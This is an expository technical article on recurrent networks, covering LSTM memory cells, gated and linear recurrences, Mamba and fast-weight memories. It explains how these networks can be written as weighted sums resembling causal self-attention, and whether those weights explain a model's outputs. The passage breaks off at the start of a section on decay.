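# Recurrent weighted sums as self-attention, and whether their weights explain a model's outputs

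## Recurrent networks, attention and the two questions

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, one element at a time. It stores information about what it has processed so far in a hidden state, a vector or matrix of fixed size. Attention instead computes a weight for each position in the sequence and adds up the positions' vectors with those weights. Researchers added attention to recurrent networks for machine translation in 2014. In 2017 the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, dropped the recurrence and kept the attention. Recurrent designs have since returned, largely because they need less computation on long sequences. Writing out the update of such a network step by step often gives a weighted sum over everything it has processed, much like the sum that attention computes. Some researchers conclude that these networks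 perform a form of self-attention, and some use the weights to explain the networks' outputs.

### Recurrent networks and gates

At step $t$ the network takes the new input vector $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The function $f$ and its learned parameters stay the same at every step, so the network can process a sequence of any length. *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) presents the textbook version, in which the state starts at zero and a second function turns the state into an output at each step. The simplest choice of $f$ multiplies the old state by one matrix and the new input by another, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function such as tanh. Processing the thousandth word takes no more computation than processing the first, but any information about the first word must persist through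 999 further updates to still be in the state by then.

The plain version overwrites the entire state each time, which makes that survival unlikely. Gates are the usual remedy. A gate is a small layer whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies other quantities by those outputs, element by element, to let them through or hold them back. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), the paper behind one widely used gated design, has the update

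$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t,$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate for the new state, $z_t$ is the gate and $\odot$ stands for element-by-element multiplication. Where $z_t$ is 0.9, that element of the state keeps nine tenths of its old value and takes one tenth of the candidate's. Where it is 1, the new word leaves no trace there. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, has separate gates for writing to its memory, retaining what is there and reading it out. Since gates take their values from the input, how long a word stays in the state depends on the words that come after it.

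### Attention and the translation alignments

Early neural translation systems used two recurrent networks. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into a single vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the single vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. They kept the encoder's hidden state at every source word instead. Before producing target word $i$, their decoder computes a score $e_{ij}$ for each source position $j$, using its own previous state and the encoder's state $h_j$. It then turns the scores into weights and takes a weighted sum:

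$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

The first formula is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and makes the weights sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each weight depends on all the scores, so if the third score rises to 2, the first weight drops to 0.42 even though its own score is unchanged. When both were trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the new system scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and the version with a single vector scored 17.82.

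The weights were also attractive because researchers could inspect them. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted them as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and read the bright cells as a word alignment. They wrote that the grid showed which source positions counted for more in generating each word. When the system translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights for "zone" favored "Area", and those for the next two French words moved back to "Economic" and then "European", as French word order requires. For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weights covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

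The habit probably caught on because the explanation seemed to come with the translation, without a separate analysis. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with the output of a conventional alignment program and found that the two could diverge. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, concludes that attention models alignments only imperfectly. Even a perfect match would show only that the weights look right to someone who knows both languages, because the system might still have used something else to choose its words. Likewise, a poor match with a dictionary alignment does not prove that the weights misrepresent what the system used.

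### Causal self-attention

Bahdanau's system weights the positions of the source sequence when producing the translation, while self-attention weights the positions of a single sequence against one another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which is built around self-attention and has no recurrent network.

Three learned matrices turn the vector $x_t$ at each position into three further vectors: a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, a key $k_t = W_K x_t$ and a value $v_t = W_V x_t$. The query represents what a position looks for, the key represents what other positions can match it by, and the value is what it contributes to the sum. In the causal form, which language models use to generate text, the output at position $t$ is

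$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp\left(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}.$$

The product $q_t^\top k_j$ is large when the query at $t$ and the key at $j$ point in similar directions. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this scaling, vectors with many entries tend to produce large scores, and the softmax can then put almost all the weight on one position early in training.

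Scardapane compares self-attention to a dictionary in a programming language. An ordinary dictionary returns the value stored under a key only when the query matches that key exactly. Self-attention compares the query with every key and returns a weighted sum of all the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

"Causal" means that position $t$ may use only itself and earlier positions. Transformers compute all positions at once during training, so they have to exclude the later ones. They set the scores of those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them a weight of exactly zero. Each attention layer in the original Transformer runs eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel, so it yields eight sets of weights for the same text. Vaswani and colleagues inspected some of them, found heads whose weights seemed to follow sentence structure,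 and suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

### Two places where weights arise

A recurrent network can be involved with attention-like weights in two quite different ways, and much confusion comes from running them together.

In the arrangement that Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, a recurrent network reads the whole text and produces a hidden state at each position, and a separate attention layer then assigns weights to those states. The model computes these weights explicitly, so anyone with access to it can print them. Most of the dispute that began in 2019 concerns this arrangement. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied text classifiers and question-answering systems in which an LSTM reads the text in both directions, an attention layer computes a weighted sum of its hidden states, and a final layer turns the sum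 into a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used the same kind of model in their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*. In both papers, each weight applies to a hidden state, which contains information about more than the word at its position. Bahdanau and colleagues had already noted that each of their hidden states contains information about the entire sentence, with a focus on the nearby words.

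The other place is the recurrence itself, with no attention layer anywhere. Take the simplest case, a state that is a single number and an update that is linear in it:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t.$$

Here $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives and $b_t$ how strongly the new input enters. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, the first step gives $h_1 = b_1 x_1$. Substituting this into the second gives $h_2 = a_2 b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$, and the third step gives

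$$h_3 = a_3 a_2 b_1\, x_1 + a_3 b_2\, x_2 + b_3\, x_3.$$

In general

$$h_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{t,j}\, x_j, \qquad w_{t,j} = \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{t} a_k\right) b_j .$$

The $w_{t,j}$ are implicit weights, which the model never outputs and doesn't compute in ordinary use. Unrolling the update reveals them, but this requires the update to be linear in the old state. If $f$ passes the old state through a tanh at each step, the contributions of the individual inputs can no longer be separated in this way.

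Claims about newer recurrent models concern weights of this second kind. Mamba is a selective state-space model, a linear recurrence whose coefficients for decay, writing and reading all depend on the input. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) unrolled this recurrence, arranged its implicit weights in a matrix with one row per output and one column per input, and called the layer a variant of causal self-attention. Earlier, in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) found a weighted sum inside the LSTM's memory and called the computation in a simplified LSTM a "cousin" of self-attention.

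The unrolled sum is a *forward* sum because $j$ never exceeds $t$, so the state at step $t$ adds up only present and past inputs. A recurrent network needs no mask for this, since it has not yet processed later inputs. The attention layers in the 2019 experiments are not forward in this sense, because they put weights on every position of a finished text. The unrolled sum is also *unnormalised*, which means that its weights need not be positive or sum to one. With every $a_t$ equal to 0.5 and every $b_t$ equal to 1, the weights after three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 1.75. If $b_2$ were negative, the second input would have a negative weight. A softmax weight of 0.5 is always half of the total, but the relative size of an implicit weight of 0.5 depends on the other weights.

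### The two questions

How closely an unrolled recurrence resembles self-attention, and which of the remaining differences matter, is mostly a question of algebra, but it also depends on definitions. In *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024) count a layer as attention if it mixes the positions' vectors linearly, using coefficients that depend on those vectors. Mamba meets this definition. Earlier state-space models mostly do not, because their coefficients are fixed after training, so an input ten steps back gets the same weight whatever the text contains. The definition requires neither a softmax nor a comparison of queries with keys, so someone who considers those essential to self-attention will not accept it.

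The other question is whether the weights show which inputs produced an output. Jain and Wallace quote a 2016 paper for the then-common view that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". The view persists in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), which describes the weights as a direct indication of what is most important to a model, but then reports that researchers disagree about whether they explain anything. The same expectation now applies to implicit weights. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) covers a Mamba-based model for judging how proteins fit together. It treats the lack of ready-made attention matrices as a gap in interpretability and uses the hidden matrices of Ali and colleagues to fill it.

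Showing that a recurrent network can be written as self-attention does not settle whether its weights explain its outputs. An ordinary attention layer's output is a weighted sum by construction, yet Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed the conclusion Jain and Wallace drew, but not that result.

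This can happen when a position has a large weight but a small value. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. The first contributes 0.009 to the sum and the second contributes 0.5, so a heat map of the weights would highlight the position that contributes less. A deeper difficulty is that the weights depend on the inputs. The equation for $h_t$ above holds for the text that the network read. If a word is deleted, the coefficients $a_k$ and $b_j$ at other positions may change in a model like Mamba, so the old weights do not give the new state. An exact account of what a network added up can therefore be a bad guide to what it would have done without a given word, which is often what people want to learn from an explanation.

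An identity can also be exact for one component of a layer without covering the others. The matrix that Ali and colleagues derived covers Mamba's recurrence, but a Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes adjacent inputs before the recurrence, and a gate, which rescales the result. Wolf and colleagues therefore included both in a larger matrix.

The 2019 findings also don't automatically transfer to implicit weights, whether they count for or against treating weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace could shuffle an attention layer's weights without changing the hidden states beneath it. In a recurrence, the weights share factors, so changing $a_3$ changes the weights of both $x_1$ and $x_2$ at step 3 and every later step.

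## The memory cell of an LSTM as a weighted sum over the past

Unrolling requires an update that is linear in the old state. At first sight an LSTM does not qualify, because it applies a tanh or a logistic function almost everywhere, but its memory cell is an exception. An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, the memory cell $c_t$ and an output vector $h_t$, which together form its hidden state. At each step it first combines the current input with the previous output in four ways, one for each $g$ among $c$, $i$, $f$ and $o$, using learned parameters $W_g$, $U_g$ and $b_g$:

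$$a_t^g = W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g .$$

The rest of the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(a_t^c)\\
i_t &= \sigma(a_t^i), \quad f_t = \sigma(a_t^f), \quad o_t = \sigma(a_t^o)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot \tilde c_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The vector $\tilde c_t$ is the new content. Levy and colleagues point out that its formula is that of a simple recurrent network, so every LSTM contains one. The input gate $i_t$ controls writing to the cell, and the output gate $o_t$ controls reading from it into $h_t$, the vector that the rest of the model receives. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of its previous content the cell keeps. Despite the gate's name, a value near 1 means that the cell keeps almost everything.

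### Unrolling the cell

Only the line for $c_t$ matters here. Once the gates have their values, that line multiplies the old cell by some numbers and adds something to it, which is linear. Starting from an empty cell, the first three steps give

$$\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= i_1 \odot \tilde c_1\\
c_2 &= i_2 \odot \tilde c_2 + f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde c_1\\
c_3 &= i_3 \odot \tilde c_3 + f_3 \odot i_2 \odot \tilde c_2 + f_3 \odot f_2 \odot i_1 \odot \tilde c_1
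\end{aligned}$$

and in general

$$c_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_j^t \odot \tilde c_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k .$$

The implicit weight on the content from step $j$ is the input gate at $j$ times every later forget gate up to the current step. Suppose the cell has a single dimension, the input gates at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the forget gates at steps 2 and 3 are 0.5 and 0.9. At step 3, the first content has a weight of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, the second has 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the third has 0.5, for a total of 1.625.

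The formula is exact for any LSTM, but the sum runs over the contents $\tilde c_j$, not the words. In a full LSTM, each content depends on $h_{j-1}$ and therefore on everything before step $j$. In the example, the first word's own content has a weight of 0.405, but the word also affects the second and third contents and the later gates, so 0.405 is not a useful measure of the word's share of the cell. *Recurrent Additive Networks* (Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer, 2017), an earlier paper with the same unrolling, noted that for this reason an LSTM's cell cannot be written as a weighted sum of the input vectors.

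They addressed this with a simpler network, the recurrent additive network, in which the content is a matrix times the current input, $\tilde c_t = W_c x_t$. This makes the cell a weighted sum of linearly transformed inputs. The gates still depend on earlier outputs, so one word can change another word's weight.

A stricter version computes the gates from the current input alone. In a single layer of this kind, a word can affect the cell only through its own term and through its forget gate, which rescales the terms of all earlier words. Deleting a word still does more than subtract its term, because it also removes that rescaling. In the example, deleting the second word removes its forget gate of 0.5, so the weight of the first word doubles from 0.405 to 0.81.

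### How much of the LSTM's performance the sum accounts for

Levy and colleagues removed components of the LSTM and retrained it to test whether its performance comes mostly from the embedded recurrent network, which would make the weighted sum a minor detail. They used four tasks: predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text; answering questions about passages from SQuAD, the Stanford question answering dataset, using two existing systems, BiDAF and DrQA; finding the grammatical structure of English sentences; and translating English into German.

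| Test | Full LSTM | Linear content | Linear content, no output gate | Linear content, gates from current input only | No gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, medium model (perplexity) | 83.9 ± 0.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Penn Treebank, large model (perplexity) | 78.8 ± 0.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| SQuAD, BiDAF (F1) | 77.5 ± 0.2 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| SQuAD, DrQA (F1) | 78.2 ± 0.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
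| Parsing (labeled attachment) | 88.05 ± 0.33 | 88.49 | 88.31 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 ± 0.1 | 37.84 | 38.36 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other rows. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and labeled attachment is the percentage of words that the parser connects to the right word with the right grammatical label. "Linear content" is the LSTM without its embedded recurrent network, and "no gates" is that network alone.

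Removing the embedded network hurts performance only slightly, and on the Penn Treebank it improves performance. The comparison also gives the full LSTM an advantage, because the experiments reused settings that earlier researchers had tuned for LSTMs. The one exception was the translation model without gates, which needed a lower learning rate to train at all. The ± figures show the spread over five runs of the full LSTM. The table gives no spread for the simplified models, so small differences between them are weak evidence that one is better than another.

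The last column is harder to interpret, because a perplexity of 140.9 could reflect either limits on what a plain recurrent network can represent or the difficulty of training one. Levy and colleagues wanted to show that gates contribute to what the network can represent, and don't just make it easier to train. The stronger evidence is that the embedded network was dispensable while the weighted sum remained.

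Making the gates depend only on the current input also hurts performance. Compared with the model that has linear content and ordinary gates, perplexity rises by 2.8 in the medium model and 6.9 in the large one, and translation loses 0.86 BLEU. Levy and colleagues call the drop modest, which seems fair for parsing but less so for the large language model. In *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) proved that a weighted finite-state machine can describe the update of a quasi-recurrent network, the type to which the model with input-only gates belongs, but not that of an LSTM. Their proofs cover an idealised "saturated" version of these networks, and they offer the extension to ordinary ones as a hypothesis with some experimental support.

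Lee and colleagues also removed the tanh from the output, so that the output is itself a weighted sum. This hurt performance on the Penn Treebank, where the perplexity was 85.5, against 82.7 for a medium LSTM. On a benchmark of about a billion words, the fully linear version had a perplexity of 47.2 and the LSTM 47.5, although the linear version had only two thirds as many recurrent parameters. On a third benchmark, for predicting text character by character, the linear version was unstable with the settings they used.

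Whether gates should depend on earlier states is still an open design question, mostly because the dependence slows training. The network must finish one step before it can compute the gates for the next. Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024) removed the dependence in *Were RNNs All We Needed?* and could then process all positions in parallel. At a length of 4,096, a training step of their minimal LSTM was 1,361 times as fast as that of an ordinary LSTM written in the same plain code. On a task that requires storing relevant symbols and ignoring the rest, a single layer scored 37.6%, two layers 85.7% and three layers 96.0%. From the second layer on, the inputs already contain information about earlier words, so the gates depend on context again. The second layer's weights therefore apply to vectors that each mix several words.

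Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) instead kept the dependence on earlier outputs in *ParaRNN*. They treat all the steps as one large system of equations and solve it by repeated linear approximation, which took three rounds in their models. This let them train adapted LSTMs and related networks with 7 billion parameters, which reached perplexity comparable to that of Transformers and Mamba2 models of similar size. Because the contents in these LSTMs still depend on earlier outputs, the implicit weights apply to mixtures of inputs.

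### The resemblance to self-attention

With linear content and no output gate, the whole layer reduces to

$$h_t = \tanh\Big(\sum_{j \le t} w_j^t \odot W_c x_j\Big).$$

Self-attention has the same structure. A function transforms each input independently of its neighbors, and context enters only through the weights. This is the reason for the "cousin" label. The full LSTM differs because context also enters through the contents being summed.

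Levy and colleagues list three differences. One is that each LSTM weight is a vector, so every dimension of the cell has its own weighted sum, whereas an attention head uses one number per position for the entire value vector. Multi-head attention falls in between, because each head uses its own number per position for a different slice of the dimensions.

The LSTM also accumulates its sum step by step. The work grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than to its square as in self-attention, but the steps must run in order. Accumulation also tends to give recent words more weight, because a forget gate below 1 shrinks existing weights and no later gate can raise them again. In the example, the second content's weight falls from 0.8 at step 2 to 0.72 at step 3, though this is still more than the third content's weight of 0.5, which enters at step 3.

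The remaining difference from self-attention is that no softmax normalizes the weights. They are positive, but their sum approaches the number of words if all the gates stay close to 1.

Some LSTM variants tie the two gates together by setting $i_t = 1 - f_t$, so that the cell makes room for exactly as much as it adds. If the first input gate is 1 and the forget gates are again 0.5 and 0.9, the later input gates must be 0.5 and 0.1. The weights at step 3 become 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and 0.1, which sum to 1. This works at any length. If $S_t$ is the sum of the weights at step $t$, then

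$$S_t = f_t S_{t-1} + (1 - f_t),$$

which equals 1 whenever $S_{t-1}$ does. The cell is then a weighted average of the contents. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, from the 2014 paper on phrase representations has tied gates too, and so do the LSTMs of Danieli and colleagues. Lee and colleagues describe the GRU as attention that operates separately on each component, and their own additive network as an unnormalised generalisation of it.

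The weights sum to exactly 1 only if the first input gate is 1 or the starting state counts as one of the terms. With a first forget gate of 0.4 and an empty starting state, the first input gate is 0.6 and the weights are 0.27, 0.45 and 0.1, which sum to 0.82. The remaining 0.18 is the weight on the empty state, equal to the product of the three forget gates. The sum approaches 1 as the text gets longer, unless the forget gates stay very close to 1.

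Tying the gates still does not reproduce a softmax. A softmax compares all the scores at once, while a tied gate only divides the cell between the new content and everything older. This leads to a further difference, which matters more for reading the weights than the three above. Take two earlier steps $i < j$ and look at one dimension of the cell. Every forget gate after step $j$ multiplies both weights, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

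$$\frac{w_i^t}{w_j^t} = \frac{i_i \prod_{k=i+1}^{j} f_k}{i_j}.$$

The right side does not depend on $t$, so the ratio stays the same at every later step. In the first example, the weights of the first two contents are 0.45 and 0.8 at step 2, and 0.405 and 0.72 at step 3, a ratio of 0.5625 both times. If the last word of a sentence makes its first word important and its second word irrelevant, the cell cannot shift weight from the second to the first. Self-attention can, because it computes new weights for each position from that position's query.

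The restriction applies within each dimension, and a cell has hundreds of dimensions. Suppose the first word has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in two dimensions, and the second has 0.1 and 0.9. Forget gates of 0.1 and 0.9 turn these into 0.09 and 0.09 for the first word, and 0.01 and 0.81 for the second. The ratio between the two words' weights is unchanged in each dimension, but the second word now has much more weight overall. An LSTM can therefore drop one kind of information and keep another if it wrote them to different dimensions.

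*xLSTM* (2024) redesigns the LSTM and lists a closely related problem, the "inability to revise storage decisions", as one of the original's three main limitations. The redesign includes exponential input gates, which can exceed 1 and let a new input outweigh what the cell already holds. But within a single dimension of the cell, the weights on two older inputs still shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

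### Pictures of the weights

Both papers from this group present the weights as a way to see how a network uses context. In an appendix, Levy and colleagues plot the length of each weight vector in a grid, like the alignment grids from translation. In the language model, common function words fade quickly, while rare words that signal the topic keep their weight over long distances. In the parser, function words that help determine the syntax are more likely to last, and the head word of a phrase tends to keep its weight until the phrase ends. The patterns differ by task in a sensible way, which is encouraging. Lee and colleagues instead draw an arrow from each word to the earlier word with the largest single weight in any dimension. In four example sentences, they find that verbs link to their arguments.

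These pictures show the weights but not the contents they multiply, so a heavily weighted word may still add almost nothing to the cell. The arrows also rank words by their largest weight in any one dimension. In a layer with 650 dimensions, a word with one weight of 0.95 and 649 weights near zero therefore ranks above a word whose weights are all 0.9. Both papers say that their illustrations give only a glimpse of what the network captures, and a handful of sentences cannot support a stronger claim.

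### Networks that keep their past states

The fixed ratios are a consequence of merging everything into one running sum. A recurrent network that stores its earlier states separately can weight them anew at every step, and researchers built such networks before the Transformer appeared. Cheng, Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, modified the LSTM so that it keeps the memory cell and the output vector from each earlier word. At step $t$ it scores every stored output vector against the current input and turns the scores into weights $s_{t,i}$ with a softmax. It then averages both the stored outputs and the stored cells with those weights. The averages take the place of $h_{t-1}$ and $c_{t-1}$ in the usual update, so the new cell is

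$$c_t = f_t \odot \sum_{i<t} s_{t,i}\, c_i + i_t \odot \tilde c_t .$$

This example uses the gates from the first example, and at step 3 the network puts a weight of 0.8 on the first stored cell and 0.2 on the second. The first cell holds 0.9 of the first content, and the second holds 0.45 of the first content and 0.8 of the second. After averaging and applying the forget gate of 0.9, the new cell contains 0.729 of the first content and 0.144 of the second. The first content has gone from about half the weight of the second at step 2 to about five times its weight, a change that an ordinary LSTM cannot make in a single dimension.

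The example also shows why the softmax weights do not fully describe how much each word contributes. Part of the first content's 0.729 arrived through the second cell, so the weight of 0.2 on that cell covers information from both words.

On the Penn Treebank, the new network had a perplexity of 108, against 115 for an LSTM with the same number of hidden units. With three layers it reached 102, while the three-layer LSTM variants ranged from 107 to 115. The baseline's perplexity is much worse than the 83.9 of Levy and colleagues, so the figures are comparable only within each paper. Although the network could use any stored state, it gave much of its attention to recent ones. Cheng and colleagues think this fits language, where long-range dependencies are relatively rare. If they are right, the LSTM's built-in preference for recent words may be less of a handicap on ordinary text than the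 algebra suggests.

This network uses more memory than an LSTM because it stores a cell and an output vector for every word, up to a set limit, while an LSTM stores only one of each however long the text is. In return, it gets flexible weights and a better training signal. A network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change at an early step would alter the final error. In a plain recurrent network, the gradient must pass back through every step in between, and it usually shrinks exponentially. In an LSTM, the direct path through the cell multiplies the gradient by each forget gate, the same product that appears in the implicit weights. With forget gates of 0.9, about 0.00003 of the gradient is left after 100 steps. Content that has almost no weight in the final cell therefore also gets almost no training signal along this path.

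Attention over stored states adds shortcuts. Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020), in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks*, analyzed a network that computes

$$h_{t+1} = \phi(V s_t + U x_{t+1} + b), \qquad s_t = h_t + \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{i,t}\, h_i,$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinearity and the $\alpha_{i,t}$ are softmax weights. They proved, under mild assumptions about the matrix $V$, that if attention is uniform over all past states, the gradient falls no faster than in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the sequence. If attention is uniform over at most $\kappa$ relevant states at each step, and the gradient needs at most $d$ jumps between such states, the bound is proportional to $1/\kappa^d$. With $\kappa$ and $d$ fixed, it doesn't shrink with length at all. Real attention is rarely uniform, but gradients measured in their trained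 networks followed the same pattern: they vanished in the LSTM and stayed stable in the models with attention.

They also found that the fully attentive network's GPU memory use grew with the square of the sequence length. In one test, they trained networks to copy ten symbols after a delay of 100 steps, then tested them on longer delays. At 2,000 steps, the LSTM's accuracy had dropped to 19%, while the attentive network's was still 92%. At 5,000 steps, the attentive network ran out of memory. Another version keeps only the most recent states and a fixed number of older ones that had received the most attention. It scored 99% at 5,000 steps, and its memory use grew only linearly.

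Copying symbols is close to an ideal case for this method because only ten inputs matter. On character-level Penn Treebank text, the LSTM scored 1.36 bits per character both with and without selective attention. The fully attentive network ran out of memory on this task too.

A recent compromise is to store one state per segment of text instead of one per word. *Memory Caching* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits a sequence of length $L$ into $N$ segments and saves the recurrent state at the end of each. Every new position then combines its current state with the saved ones, which takes computation proportional to $N \times L$. The method is an ordinary recurrent network when there is only one segment, and its computation grows quadratically with $L$, as in a Transformer, when there are as many segments as words. In the version that performed best overall, each position weights the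 segments by their similarity to the current input.

One of the models they tested the method on was a recurrent model whose state is itself a small neural network. When the task was to find a number hidden in a text of about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), caching raised this model's accuracy from 28.2% to 54.8%, while a Transformer reached 94.2%. On general language benchmarks, the average score rose only from 50.5 to 51.4 for models with 760 million parameters. The weights on segments are explicit, but each one covers a whole segment, so a high weight does not show which words in the segment the model used.

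## Queries and keys in recurrent models

Cheng and colleagues' network can reweight earlier positions at every step because it stores a state for each word. A network with a fixed-size state can do something similar if the state is a matrix and each position reads it with a query. The simplest example is causal self-attention without the softmax.

### Attention without the softmax

Suppose the weight of position $j$ is the query–key score itself, with no exponential and no division by a total. The score is a single number, so it can move to the other side of $v_j$. The query is the same in every term, so it can leave the sum:

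$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t^\top k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_t = S_t q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top .$$

The outer product $v_j k_j^\top$ is a matrix containing the product of each entry of the value with each entry of the key. If the value and key each have 64 entries, $S_t$ has 4,096 entries, regardless of the text's length. The attention expression on the left equals the recurrent expression on the right for every input.

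In a small example, the keys have two entries and the values are single numbers, so the state is a row of two numbers.

| Step | Key | Value | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 4 | (2, 4) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, 3) |

In the attention form, the query (1, 0) has scores of 1, 0 and 1 with the three keys, so the output is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The query (0, 1) has scores of 0, 1 and 1, so the output is 0 + 4 − 1 = 3. The recurrent form gives the same two outputs without computing the individual scores, by taking the dot product of the final state (1, 3) with each query.

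Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, treat masked attention as one function and the two routes as algorithms for computing it, which multiply the same quantities in a different order. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, explain that the attention route takes more arithmetic but often runs faster on texts of moderate length, because a GPU can process all positions at once. Training code therefore often splits the text into chunks of 64 or 128 positions, uses the attention route within each chunk and passes a state from one chunk to the next. A model trained this way does compute some of its implicit weights, those between positions in the same chunk.

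The softmax blocks the rearrangement because the exponential of $q_t^\top k_j$ does not split into a finite vector that depends on the query and another that depends on the key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a score that does split, $\phi(q_t)^\top \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ transforms each vector separately. They kept the division by the total, which needs a second running sum:

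$$y_t = \frac{S_t\, \phi(q_t)}{z_t^\top \phi(q_t)}, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t\, \phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t).$$

Their $\phi$ makes every entry positive by adding 1 to positive entries and mapping negative ones to values between 0 and 1. A model with this linear attention generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast as an ordinary Transformer. Most later versions drop the denominator, and many also drop $\phi$, which leaves the simple recurrence above.

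The title *Transformers are RNNs* is exactly right for linear attention. It holds for an ordinary Transformer only in principle, because the $\phi$ that reproduces the exponential has infinitely many entries, so the state would have infinitely many too. Irie and Gershman (2025) report in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that the 2020 design also largely lags behind softmax attention in performance.

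### Fast weights

The same kind of memory appeared about three decades earlier. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) trained one network to change the weights of another while both processed a sequence. The first, "slow" network's weights stay the same after training, while the second, "fast" network's weights change at every step and serve as short-term memory.

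Giving the slow network one output per fast weight would require many outputs, so Schmidhuber's alternative uses one for each unit where fast connections start and one for each unit where they end. Each fast weight changes by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects. In today's terms, the slow network produces a key and a value and adds their outer product to the fast weights.

The experiments were tiny. In one, the system had to switch on its output when event B occurred for the first time since the last event A, with arbitrary delays in between. The version that used products learned this within 800 time steps, although neither network had any recurrent connections. In another, the system had to remember which of three slots a driver had parked a car in. The version with one output per weight learned this within 6,000 steps.

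The 1991 system differs slightly from linear attention. It has no separate query, because the current input goes straight into the fast network, and it reads the fast weights before updating them. In the experiments, it also passed each fast weight through a logistic function after every change, to keep the weight between 0 and 1. That nonlinearity prevents exact unrolling into a weighted sum, as a tanh does in a plain recurrent network. *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, the 1992 paper that later work usually cites, describes the same pair of networks.

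In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed that if the old update has no squashing function and the model computes a separate query, the equations are those of attention without softmax. Schmidhuber was making a case for his own early work, but the algebra is easy to check. Irie and Gershman point to a 2016 paper that had already derived the equivalence for a related network, and to a 1964 result about perceptrons with the same mathematics. Schmidhuber contributed a memory that a network learns to write to using products. Katharopoulos and colleagues turned the attention layer of a Transformer into a recurrence and showed how much time this saves. Schlag and colleagues connected these two lines of work and proposed a better way to write to the memory, the delta rule.

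### Decay and the query

Nothing ever leaves the memory in the simple recurrence. Many later models therefore shrink the old state before adding to it:

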